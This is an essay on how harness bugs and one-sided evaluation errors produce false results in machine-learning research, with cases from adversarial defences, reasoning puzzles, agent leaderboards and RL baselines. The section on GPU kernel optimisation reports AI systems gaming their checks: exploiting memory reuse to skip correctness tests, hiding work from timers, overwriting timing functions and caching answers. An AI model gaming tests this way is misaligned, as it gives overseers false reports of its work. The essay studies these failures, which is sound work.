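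In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) investigated how common this was among nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The defences' inventors had claimed, without a mathematical proof, that they were robust against an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven relied on masked gradients.

Athalye and colleagues built a different attack for each cause. For steps such as rounding that have no useful gradient, they used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step to classify the image but calculates the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. That is nearly true, since a defence of this kind is meant to alter images only slightly. For defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that process the image through a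 long loop, which makes the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem so that the attack could avoid the loop.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits that the defences' inventors had set. Tested on their own, the six kept 0% to 9% accuracy and the seventh kept 55%. The two defences that didn't mask gradients both trained the model on adversarial examples. The better known of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and its inventors had already run all the tests for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

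The inventors mistakenly took the failure of their attacks as evidence that no attack would succeed. The attacks were genuine, and most were coded correctly, but they were unsuited to these defences, sometimes because the inventors had deliberately built in a step with no gradient.

Six years later, the same misreading got through peer review, this time caused by a coding error. In 2024, IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence that filters noise out of an input before a model classifies it. Sabre's inventors claimed it was three times more robust than the best existing defence, cutting the success rate of the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at an ε of 8/255.

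Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that some of the published numbers were impossible. The Sabre paper reported 92.66% accuracy at an ε of 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by that much can turn every image the same mid-grey, and a classifier can only guess when all the images are identical. On a set of spoken commands, Sabre was also more accurate under a 20-step attack (95.68%) than under no attack (83.57%). GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a published checklist and screenshots of the paper.

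The cause was one line in the evaluation code, which wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, a technique for exposing masked gradients. BPDA helps when a step has no usable gradient, but Sabre's filter had one, and the wrapper masked it by replacing it with a poor one. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell below 5% at an ε of 0.3. It fell to 0% when he also let the attack run for 100 steps instead of 7. On CIFAR-10, removing the wrapper reduced accuracy to 0% at the original limit.

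Sabre's inventors accepted that result and changed the code, then changed it twice more. Carlini broke each new version with an edit about as small as the first.

| Version | What obstructed the attack | Carlini's edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A BPDA wrapper that wasn't needed | Remove the wrapper | 0% accuracy on both datasets |
| Second | Rounding, with a faulty gradient that pointed away from adversarial examples | Add a wrapper | 0% on CIFAR-10, but the attack succeeded on only 21% of MNIST digits |
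| Third (late May 2024) | Rounding to eight levels, with a gradient of exactly zero | Skip the rounding while attacking | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth (4 June 2024) | Unknown, though the attack's steps raised accuracy | Reverse the direction of the steps | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

The second version's MNIST figure is less impressive than it looks. That version turned every pixel black or white, and a 2017 paper had reported that attacks succeed on just 13% of digits when this is the only defence.

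The inventors first said that rounding had always been part of Sabre and was too unimportant to describe in the paper. They later said that they had used the fourth version, which has no rounding, in their experiments. Carlini points out that these statements can't both be true. When he ran the inventors' own attack on the fourth version, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 100%, compared with the 93% reported in the paper.

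They replied to the objection about ε = 0.5 that the theory was sound but "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". That is correct, and it is also why a failed attack is poor evidence of a good defence. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to the filter having a stronger effect on noisier inputs. This might account for some of the gain on speech, but a filter can't help a classifier identify an image that has been turned uniformly grey.

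Nobody has published a forecast that Sabre's inventors made before their experiments, so we can only assume the usual expectation that a new defence will work. The evidence about delay is better than in most cases. Neither the inventors nor the reviewers challenged the impossible 92.66% before it was published, but the same team reworked the same code three times by early June in response to an unwelcome 0%. Public criticism would make anyone recheck, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of a welcome number.

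By 2025 and 2026, much of this kind of testing had moved from images to language models, where the attacker writes a prompt meant to make the model break its rules. Attacks on text more often try different wordings than follow a gradient, so gradient masking matters less. Researchers still count an attack that finds nothing as evidence that the defence works, whether the defence was sound, the search was weak or the harness never delivered the prompt.

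### Puzzles with no solution

When researchers predict failure, a test that nobody could pass will confirm their prediction. In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of puzzle to reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before answering. They made each puzzle larger, collected 25 attempts at each size, and reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain point.

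One of the four puzzles was River Crossing. N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues set k to 2 for up to three pairs and to 3 for more. A simulator played through each model's list of moves and marked it right or wrong.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, states that a boat for four or more can carry any number of pairs across, but a smaller boat for k people can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs, which is three pairs with a boat for two and five with a boat for three. From six pairs upwards, no correct list of moves exists, so the simulator correctly rejected every list, and a flawless solver would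 have scored zero, just as a collapsed model would.

A short program could have caught this before anyone tested a model on the puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study that uses the same puzzle, counts 2^(2n+1) possible arrangements of n pairs and a boat. For six pairs that is 8,192, few enough for a laptop to search completely.

Lawsen says that models got zero for correctly recognising an impossible puzzle, but doesn't say how often this happened. Shojaee and colleagues kept only replies that listed moves in the requested format, so their filter may have discarded replies that only declared the puzzle impossible, instead of scoring them zero.

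The critique also contained a believable mistake. Another of the four puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, asks the solver to move a stack of N disks between pegs, which takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Lawsen argued that the models had run out of room to write. He first assumed that a model writes out its full list of moves again at every step, so that an allowance of 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) would run out at six or seven disks, close to where the models began to fail. In practice, models write the final list once, and at ten tokens a move the same allowance covers about 12 disks. After commenters pointed this out, Lawsen corrected the calculation and argued instead that models choose to stop early. The first estimate had matched his hypothesis almost perfectly, so the result gave little reason to question the assumption behind it.

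Shojaee and colleagues later removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Towers of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They say they made the first cut because larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They don't state that the puzzles they removed had no solution.

They maintain that their main finding stands, and on that narrow point they are right. Most of the models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which has an 11-move solution and only 128 arrangements to consider, and some made their first illegal move as early as move 4. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, well before the models could have run out of tokens. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. None of these results depends on the impossible puzzles. The paper did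 lose its evidence from River Crossing above five pairs, so *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* limited its own River Crossing tests to solvable cases, where a zero would count as a failure of reasoning.

There is a separate dispute about whether the remaining failures reveal a fundamental limit. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are well known, so writing one is little evidence that a model can carry out the steps itself. That seems fair for the Tower of Hanoi. But their experiments covered models from early 2025 (such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1), whose failures can't establish a limit on later models.

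The impossible puzzles clearly produced the result that the paper argued for, in the same shape as the results from the other three puzzles. There is no dated prediction to compare it with. The agreement can't have kept outside readers from noticing the error for long, because Lawsen's comment is dated 10 June 2025, the same month as the paper. It may well have kept the researchers themselves from noticing sooner, since they had no reason to question another zero at the end of a falling curve.

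### An optimiser looks for the bug

In the cases so far, a bug gave the hoped-for result without anyone searching for one that would. An optimiser searches for high scores, so it can find such bugs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from the company Sakana AI in which language models write *kernels*, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The harness compares each kernel's output with that of a standard PyTorch version and times the kernel. It then shows the models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and prompts them to write better ones. Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025).

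A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated. It had found what Lange and colleagues call a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. They don't describe the mechanism in detail, but here is one way it could work. Suppose a harness computes the right answer, releases the memory that held it, and then runs a kernel that does nothing. If the kernel's output is assigned the same block of memory, the right answer is already there, so the kernel passes the check with a very short runtime.

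Lange and colleagues report that they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the test, but they now say that the exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases". In its public statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company instead wrote "a number of cases". According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the true gain closer to 10% to 100% (a 100% gain doubles the speed).

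A small percentage of cases can do a great deal of damage when the system keeps only the winners. Sakana's archive holds 30,615 kernels for 250 tasks, or about 120 per task. Suppose, for illustration, that one kernel in 200 slips past the check and appears 50 times faster, while no honest kernel is more than twice as fast. A kernel picked at random has a 0.5% chance of being fake. But the chance that at least one of 120 is fake is

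1 − (1 − 1/200)^120 ≈ 45%,

and any fake will beat every honest kernel. Nearly half the tasks would then report a fake as their best result, although 99.5% of the kernels were honest. The real figure could be worse, because the system shows its fastest kernels to the models as examples to build on, and a successful trick can spread.

Faulty code rarely lands near the hoped-for result by chance, but an optimiser selects for that result. If a program ranks kernels by measured speed, a bug that makes a kernel look fast raises its rank just as a real improvement would.

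Selection distorts extreme results the most. The report's median speedup, 1.52 times across the 186 tasks on which a kernel at least matched PyTorch, is less likely to be distorted than its claims of 50 times or more, because a few absurd values barely move a median. That September, a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reported an average speedup of 3.13 times for a revised system on 200 of the same benchmark's tasks. Excluding the tasks with known loopholes reduced the average to 1.49 times. Some kernels had shown fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and not all of these came from faulty checking code. For example, some tasks had outputs that hardly changed from one input to the next, so a kernel could skip much of the work and still match. The new harness tests each kernel with several inputs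 and starting states and times it in more than one way.

Other teams have had the same problem. The harness in *CUDA-L1* (2025) stopped timing when the chip's main queue of work was empty. A model in training learned to put work in other queues, which weren't timed. Of its 250 kernels, 82 did this, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18 times. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks and a reviewing model rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common violation was computing at lower precision than the task required, but 134 kernels overwrote the timing functions and 67 saved their answers during the correctness check and reused them during timing. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screens Sakana's archive before comparing results with it. For each task, the researchers take the fastest kernel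 marked correct and, if it games the test, reject it and check the next fastest.

Sakana's case fits the expected regime only in part. The company wanted faster kernels and the flaw made kernels look faster, but there is no record that anyone had predicted gains of 100 times. Many readers found gains that large implausible, and the results drew immediate attention. The report is dated 20 February 2025, and the company had admitted the problem by 24 February. Speedups of 1.6 times would have been much closer to what people expected, and the exploit might have lasted far longer.

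A researcher can also act as the optimiser. If she tunes a defence against a fixed attack, she will keep the changes that raise measured robust accuracy, but she can't tell from the score whether a change strengthened the defence or broke the attack. After enough rounds, she has probably kept some of both. This may be how the revisions of Sabre came to mask gradients in several ways without anyone intending it.

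## How do one-sided errors create a predicted difference?

Most claims in machine learning are comparisons, so an error that affects both arms equally usually does little harm, while a one-sided error can look like a real difference. Let a and b be the true scores of two systems, and let d and e be the errors that the harness adds to them. The measured difference is

(a + d) − (b + e) = (a − b) + (d − e).

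If d equals e, the errors cancel. If the two systems are equally good, a − b is zero and the whole measured difference is error.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of the questions correctly, but a script overlooks some correct answers because of how the models write them:

- If it overlooks 5% of both models' correct answers, the difference is 70 × 0.95 − 70 × 0.95 = 0 points.
- If it overlooks 5% of the first model's and 25% of the second's, the difference is 70 × 0.95 − 70 × 0.75 = 14 points.

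More data won't remove this false difference but will make the researcher more confident in it. The 95% interval is about 14 ± 4.3 points with 1,000 questions per model and 14 ± 0.4 with 100,000.

These errors often correlate with the variable under study. A new model, prompt or training method usually changes the length or format of answers or the way a conversation ends, and harness code depends on all of these. For example, the wrapper that weakened attacks on Sabre enclosed a filter that rival defences didn't have.

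### A grader that ran half the time

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public ranking of AI agents, built to give researchers one shared harness. One of its benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, asks an agent to change flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models on it under two *scaffolds*, the programs that give a model its tools and decide when it acts. The Tool-Calling scaffold was written for this benchmark, while HAL's own Generalist scaffold is meant for many benchmarks. In 41 of the 50 tasks, the reference solution uses the airline's database. On those tasks, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall, and it scored lower with eight of the nine models.

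Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced this gap to the grader. TAU-bench grades a conversation only if the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as one that hands the customer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist tends to finish its work, send one closing message and exit. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the marker, so the grader never runs and HAL stores a zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

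HAL publishes its logs, so Liu could replay the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's environment without running any agent again. Liu then applied the benchmark's own grading rule to the conversations the grader had skipped. The Generalist's accuracy over all its runs on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the 13-point gap between the two agents disappeared.

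The tie is an average over models that still differ, as these five show:

| Model | Tool-Calling, regraded | Generalist, published | Generalist, regraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, but mostly by a few points, which is too small a gap to distinguish from zero with 40 to 82 conversations per model. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only model for which the gap reversed.

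Some of the recovered successes also required little of the agent. Many of the 41 tasks only require the agent to look something up, and TAU-bench passes those whenever the database ends up unchanged, so an agent that did nothing could pass. Most of the Generalist's improvement comes from these tasks. Tool-Calling benefits from the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but it is weaker evidence of ability than the overall scores suggest. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. Those gains are genuine, since in all 23 newly passed conversations the agent had made the required change itself.

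Leaving out the ungraded conversations would have been wrong too. If the 51% also holds on these 41 tasks, the Generalist would then have scored about 0.59, because the skipped conversations succeeded less often than the graded ones.

HAL's cost column also had a one-sided error. HAL uses a tracing library to log every model call. When a wrapper program passes a call to the provider's software, the library records both layers, and HAL's code added up the cost of both. Reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, depending on the scaffold and the provider. Because only some costs doubled, the error could change the ranking by cost. On SciCode, a coding benchmark, all ten runs of one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs of the other two were listed at about twice their true cost. HAL listed one airline run at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99, and both are believable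 prices for 50 tasks.

The logs contained another error that could mislead anyone studying agents' behaviour. TAU-bench's grader replays the reference solution to find the correct final state of the database, and HAL stored those steps as if the agent had taken them. These steps appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent called no tools, but the record shows the complete correct sequence.

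Liu also examined τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench. It provides a command for regrading saved conversations with newer code. For four files of telecom tasks, the command failed to recognise the type of agent because it looks for one exact name, so it rebuilt the test environment without the simulated user's tools. It printed a warning each time a replayed action failed but continued grading. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, while a similar file with the expected name kept its recorded score. Anyone who knew the old scores would notice such a fall, but someone who saw only a new score of 0.17 might conclude that the agent was weak.

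Even a regrade that works as intended can make a comparison one-sided if it covers only some of the results. τ²-bench's maintainers revised the criteria for 14 of their 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded four older files, 77 of 800 results flipped, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed places. The maintainers had also announced, with a warning, a change to the code that grades the banking tasks. That change moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

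Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all of them, and the leaderboard now carries notices dated 5 October. The notices describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers can't directly compare with Tool-Calling's, and warn that the overstated costs vary from row to row. As of 3 November, HAL had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived data, and τ²-bench's maintainers had not replied. Liu's first report wrongly counted 73 of the Generalist's conversations as ungraded because Liu had looked for the grader's steps only at the end of each record. Liu has since corrected this mistake.

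The published gap looked natural, since most people would guess that a specialised agent beats a general one. Liu says a reader could conclude that "generality costs accuracy", but there is no record that HAL's team predicted this. The case is therefore a one-sided error with a plausible result, and there is no evidence that it stayed hidden because it agreed with a hypothesis. Liu proposes printing the share of conversations graded beside each score, which would have exposed the problem whether or not the gap had been predicted.

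### A model that wrote too much

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, July 2026) asked whether a second AI model can improve the tests that a first one writes, and had a hypothesis on record. A program plants small faults, called mutants, in Python code. One model, the Tester, writes tests, and a mutant is "killed" if it makes a test fail. Another model, the Critic, then sees the surviving mutants and writes tests to kill them.

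The Tester was always Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Before any paid run, Otterson committed in writing to the hypothesis that a Critic from a different provider, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, would kill more of the survivors than Claude Sonnet 5 would as the Critic. Otterson also promised to report a null result just as prominently.

The first analysis supported the hypothesis overwhelmingly. It found 217 mutants that only the version with OpenAI's Critic had killed, and none that only the version with Claude's had. If each such mutant were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of a split that lopsided would be

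2 × (1/2)^217 ≈ 9.5 × 10^−66.

A p-value this small rules out chance, but not a fault in the harness. The harness cut Claude's replies off at 16,000 tokens and set no limit for the OpenAI model, which wrote far less. It credited each truncated reply with no kills and rejected it with a note that didn't mention length. Otterson let no model judge another's work, to keep the comparison neutral, but the cap still biased it against Claude.

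Of the 217 mutants, 32 came from one project, where both of Claude's replies had stopped at exactly 16,000 tokens. In a rerun with a higher cap, Claude's Critic killed 32 more mutants and matched the OpenAI Critic at 68 of 69. The other 185 came from a second project, where four reruns failed for technical reasons, so Otterson dropped that project. That left five mutants in favour of the OpenAI Critic and none against. The resulting p-value is 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, above the 0.05 threshold Otterson had set in advance.

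The corrected result doesn't show that the two Critics are equally good. Otterson never got a valid second measurement for the project that produced most of the original effect. On three of the other four projects, both Critics killed nearly everything, which left little room for a difference.

The cap also weakened an effect that was probably real. Otterson's other hypothesis was that adding a Critic beats asking the Tester once. With the cap in place, the Critic arm did better on 79 mutants and the Tester alone did better on 5. After the correction, the split was 105 to 0, though part of the change may be luck because the models wrote new tests in the reruns. The same bug therefore inflated the difference in one comparison and shrank it in another, depending on which arm contained the long-winded model.

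Otterson then ran a better-controlled experiment in which both Critics started from identical test suites, five for each of four projects. Claude's Critic killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants, and the OpenAI Critic's rate was 17.8 points higher (95% interval 3.9 to 34.7). Of the 66 extra kills, 39 came from a single run in which the harness rejected one of Claude's replies for its formatting and cut the next one off at the new limit of 32,000 tokens. Without that run, the gap was 12.9 points. The harness now reported when replies hit the new limit, which happened three times in this experiment. It still can't detect a cut-off reply from the OpenAI model, for which it sets no limit.

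The two set-ups may really differ, but this is much less certain than the first p-value implied, and part of the difference reflects how well each model fits the harness. The paper discloses that an AI assistant drafted the manuscript from the saved records under Otterson's direction, and Otterson reports that every figure was checked against those records.

Automatic checks had already caught several other silent faults in the study, but they missed the cap because it produced a believable rejection note instead of a crash. After all the runs and the analysis were complete, an adversarial review found the cap by examining why those particular replies kept failing.

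This is stronger evidence of a bug in the expected regime than the HAL case. Otterson wrote the hypothesis down first, the false result agreed with it, and Otterson observes that publishing that result would have broken no rule. It is less clear that the agreement delayed the discovery, because the reviewer started from the rejected replies, which would have been there whatever the result.

### Parsers and keyword lists

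A harness has to extract models' answers from their outputs before it can compare them. In late 2024, government AI institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same maths benchmark on the same model with the same kind of prompt, and got different scores. They traced the difference to how they parsed outputs and how many tokens they allowed. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites this disagreement as the reason for a larger study, which collected 62,808 results from six models in four configurations on four safety benchmarks.

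The study nearly reported two false results. In the first, a faulty regular expression for extracting multiple-choice answers produced a 48-point gap on one benchmark. The scores on both sides looked normal, and its author found the fault only by reading raw replies next to their scores. The gap was larger than most effects safety researchers hope to find, which suggests that size alone doesn't reliably prompt a check.

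The other problem was the common method of detecting refusals by searching replies for certain keywords. This method easily classifies a one-line refusal of a dangerous request, but it can count a long refusal as partial compliance, because the explanation may mention the dangerous subject several times. If one model explains its refusals more than another, or explains more under one scaffold, the method turns a difference in style into an apparent difference in safety. Compared with scoring by a language model grader, keyword scoring would have created or reversed five findings.

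In a third result, a scaffold that splits each task among several model calls lowered safety scores by 7.3 points. The author traced the individual calls and found that at most 4% still contained the multiple-choice options, so the models were answering a different kind of question. Keeping the options recovered 40% to 89% of the loss, which suggests that much of the apparent scaffold effect came from the missing options.

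The author registered five directional predictions and three failed, so the study was hardly set up to confirm the author's beliefs. The post doesn't report whether the 48-point gap matched any of the five. The author also built the evaluation code with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, which received the highest safety scores. Code written with a model's help may suit that model's style of answer, which is another way for a harness to favour one arm. The author acknowledges this risk and reports that the main conclusions hold without that model.

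### Baselines that score too low

Researchers who propose a new method usually want it to beat the old one, so they have little reason to question a low baseline. In 2025, this problem led to a dispute over *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a kind of training in which a program checks a model's answers, mostly to maths and coding problems, and rewards the correct ones. Researchers report the gain as the trained model's score minus the score of the base model it started from.

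In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers on such training. They found that most of the papers reported much lower scores for the base models than those from the models' developers or from standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the base model's score from these other sources was higher than the trained model's score. They suspected that the low scores came from unsuitable answer formats and parsing, unusual sampling settings, short token limits and prompts without worked examples.

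The best-known of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported a strange result: training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The paper put the model's accuracy before training at about 49%, while Chandak and colleagues cite a standardised score of 64.3%. If the base score was too low but the score after training was right, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 6 points.

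But the better evaluation might also have raised the trained model's score by 15 points. The two errors would then cancel, and the gain would remain. Chandak and colleagues could not test this, because they knew of no published weights for the trained models. Their comparison with outside scores shows that the baselines were low, but not that the error was one-sided. Their second argument doesn't require a one-sided error. If better prompts and settings alone bring the base model up to the trained model's level, the training has not been shown to teach it any new reasoning.

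*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (2025), by the Spurious Rewards team, addresses the varying baselines. It reports that the team's results hold across several prompts, which partly answers the complaint. It also reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4%, more than any established prompt did. That seems to support the critics' case as much as the team's, since it shows that the base model was scoring far below its potential. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise lists 50.6% for this model with its usual chat template and 68.5% without it, although the first figure comes from a single attempt and the second is an average over 16.

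According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research, the gains from random rewards mostly did not appear in other model families and largely vanished on a newer maths contest. Researchers still disagree about whether the gains came from a quirk of the training algorithm, test problems that Qwen had already seen, or the strength of the base model.

A direct test needs the outputs of both models, scored in two ways. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, ran it on models whose weights are public. Maths training teaches a model to put its final answer inside a LaTeX box, and many scoring scripts look there first. On 500 science questions, a script that reads only the box found that training had raised accuracy by 30.6 points. A script that also accepts an answer stated in the text, such as "the correct answer is B", found a gain of 9.8 points in the same outputs. The difference,

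30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points,

is what Lyu calls the format gain, and it makes up 68% of the reported gain.

Across three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics and four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the gain. When Lyu had language models read a sample of the replies instead of using the second script, the share was 77%. Among the outputs from which Lyu's script could read an answer, 58.3% of the trained models' outputs contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the base models'.

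But on ordinary maths problems, both kinds of model boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, and the format gain was close to zero. A team that tested its scoring script on maths, the subject it trained on, would have found nothing wrong. This also suggests that missed boxes don't explain the low MATH-500 baselines in the earlier dispute, at least for these models and prompts.

Lyu's figures are not corrections to any published score. Lyu chose the prompts and ran some of the scripts on benchmarks that the scripts' developers don't use them for. On a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

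The choice of grader can also affect comparisons between other kinds of model. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-14B beat the instruction-tuned version on MATH-500 by 10.8 points with a standard grader, but by only 0.8 points with another grader, Math-Verify. A researcher who wanted to show that instruction tuning can hurt performance would have found strong support in the 10.8-point lead.

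### A baseline that nobody had trained properly

A comparison can be unfair even when the score is correct. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) investigated papers on methods that train a model on worked solutions and by reinforcement learning at the same time. These papers claim that their methods beat the standard recipe, which trains on worked solutions first and then uses reinforcement learning. Several of them used baselines trained with software that contained two bugs.

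The worse bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into smaller pieces and adds up the corrections to the model from each piece. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed passed on only the first piece's corrections. Training still ran and the model improved, but it learned from a fraction of the data. The new methods used other software without this bug, so the bug held back only the baseline.

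The second bug averaged the error within each piece and then averaged those averages. Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average error of 1 and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 2. The true average is 1.9, but the code gives 1.5. The two calculations agree when all the pieces have the same length, as they usually do in the earlier stage of training for which programmers wrote this code. This regime-limited error began to matter when researchers reused the code on worked solutions of varying length. The bug affected early versions of the software behind the new methods as well as the baselines.

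Correcting both bugs raised the baseline's average after the first stage from 48.3 to 54.0. After both stages, the standard recipe averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best published result for a combined method. With a Llama model it led by 22.2 points. One combined method still did better on questions outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9. That method's own baseline had been weak because of poorly chosen training settings, not a bug. Limozin and colleagues took most of the rival scores from the original papers and retrained only two of those methods, once each, so the exact margins are less certain than the direction.

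The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024, about 19 months before their paper. Gains of a few points over a standard recipe are very common in the field, so they probably drew less suspicion than the claim that random rewards teach mathematics. However, none of these papers records a forecast of its gain, and the bug could have gone unnoticed just because it was in a rarely used memory-saving mode, whatever the researchers hoped to find.

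### One metric, several settings

Comparisons can also become one-sided when each team calculates its own score but copies its rivals' scores from their papers. *MassSpecGym* is a benchmark for identifying molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark and found evaluation problems in at least 18. Some problems were leaked test data, and others were different ways of calculating a metric with the same name.

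Researchers check whether a predicted molecule is correct by comparing its InChIKey, a 27-character code, with that of the right molecule. The first 14 characters describe which atoms are connected, and later ones include their arrangement in space, which a mass spectrum often can't reveal. A system called FRIGID has the right molecule among its ten best guesses for 12.23% of spectra if only the first 14 characters have to match, and for 6.80% if all 27 do. The next-best system on that measure, FOAM, scores 10.28% on the corrected leaderboard. Anyone who required all 27 characters to match for FRIGID but copied FOAM's figure would wrongly rank FOAM higher. At least one team put itself at this kind of disadvantage by reporting its 27-character accuracy in its main text.

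Liu and colleagues show that such settings can reorder a ranking, but they don't show that this has happened often. When they corrected the leaderboard for generating molecules from spectra, the scores changed but the order of the methods stayed largely the same.

The largest distortion on that leaderboard came from a reused component. MIST, a program that turns a spectrum into a description of a molecule, pads shorter spectra with blanks when it processes several at once. It should ignore the blanks, but an early version gave them extra weight. With one saved copy of MIST, a system built on it identified 31.75% of molecules when it processed 24 spectra at a time and 10.73% when it processed them one at a time. With a properly trained copy, the system identified 3.29%. The blanks may not explain all of this, because Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the first copy from its documented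 training recipe. Several teams had built on the first copy, even though no other valid entry on the corrected leaderboard exceeds 9.05%.

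## How common are coding errors, and which ones get caught?

The errors described so far were all caught, so they can't show how common such errors are. To estimate that, researchers have searched batches of published papers for mistakes, or planted bugs in working code to see what happens. Each method detects only some kinds of error, and neither is good at detecting a wrong score that looks right.

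### Errors in published papers

The easiest check uses only the numbers printed in a paper. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, applied it to 49 papers on programs that predict which software modules are defective. These papers usually report several scores for the same predictions, and those scores must be consistent with each other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 modules are defective and a paper reports a recall of 50% and a precision of 80%. The program must have found 50 of the defective modules and raised about 12 false alarms, so its accuracy must be about 94%. If the paper reports 85% accuracy, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

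Of the 2,456 results in the 49 papers, 262 (10.7%) failed a check of this kind. Another 715 were reported with too little information to check, and 15% of the checkable results failed. The failures were spread over 16 papers. The number of papers with errors rises to 22, or 45%, if we include those that ran many significance tests without correcting for the number of tests, which is more a statistical mistake than a coding one. The 262 contradictions aren't all bugs, since a typing error has the same effect, and Shepperd and colleagues say they can't identify the causes.

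An error that changes all the scores consistently will pass this check. For example, if a script drops the replies it can't parse and computes every metric from the rest, precision, recall and accuracy will still be consistent with each other.

Somebody has to read the code to find an error like that. Economists and political scientists have done this on a large scale through the Institute for Replication, which organises teams to rerun and check recent papers. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, 2026) reports the results for 110 studies published in 2022 and 2023. The teams found coding errors in about 25% of them, not counting small nuisances such as missing software packages. Some authors had defined a variable wrongly or used a different model from the one described in the article. In the most serious cases, the data contained many duplicated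 observations, or the main treatment variable was mislabelled for many or all observations. Not all the errors affected the studies' conclusions.

The same project found that 85% of the studies were *computationally reproducible*, meaning that the authors' code and data gave the published results when somebody else ran them. A study can pass that test and still contain a bug, because faulty code will give the same wrong number every time it runs.

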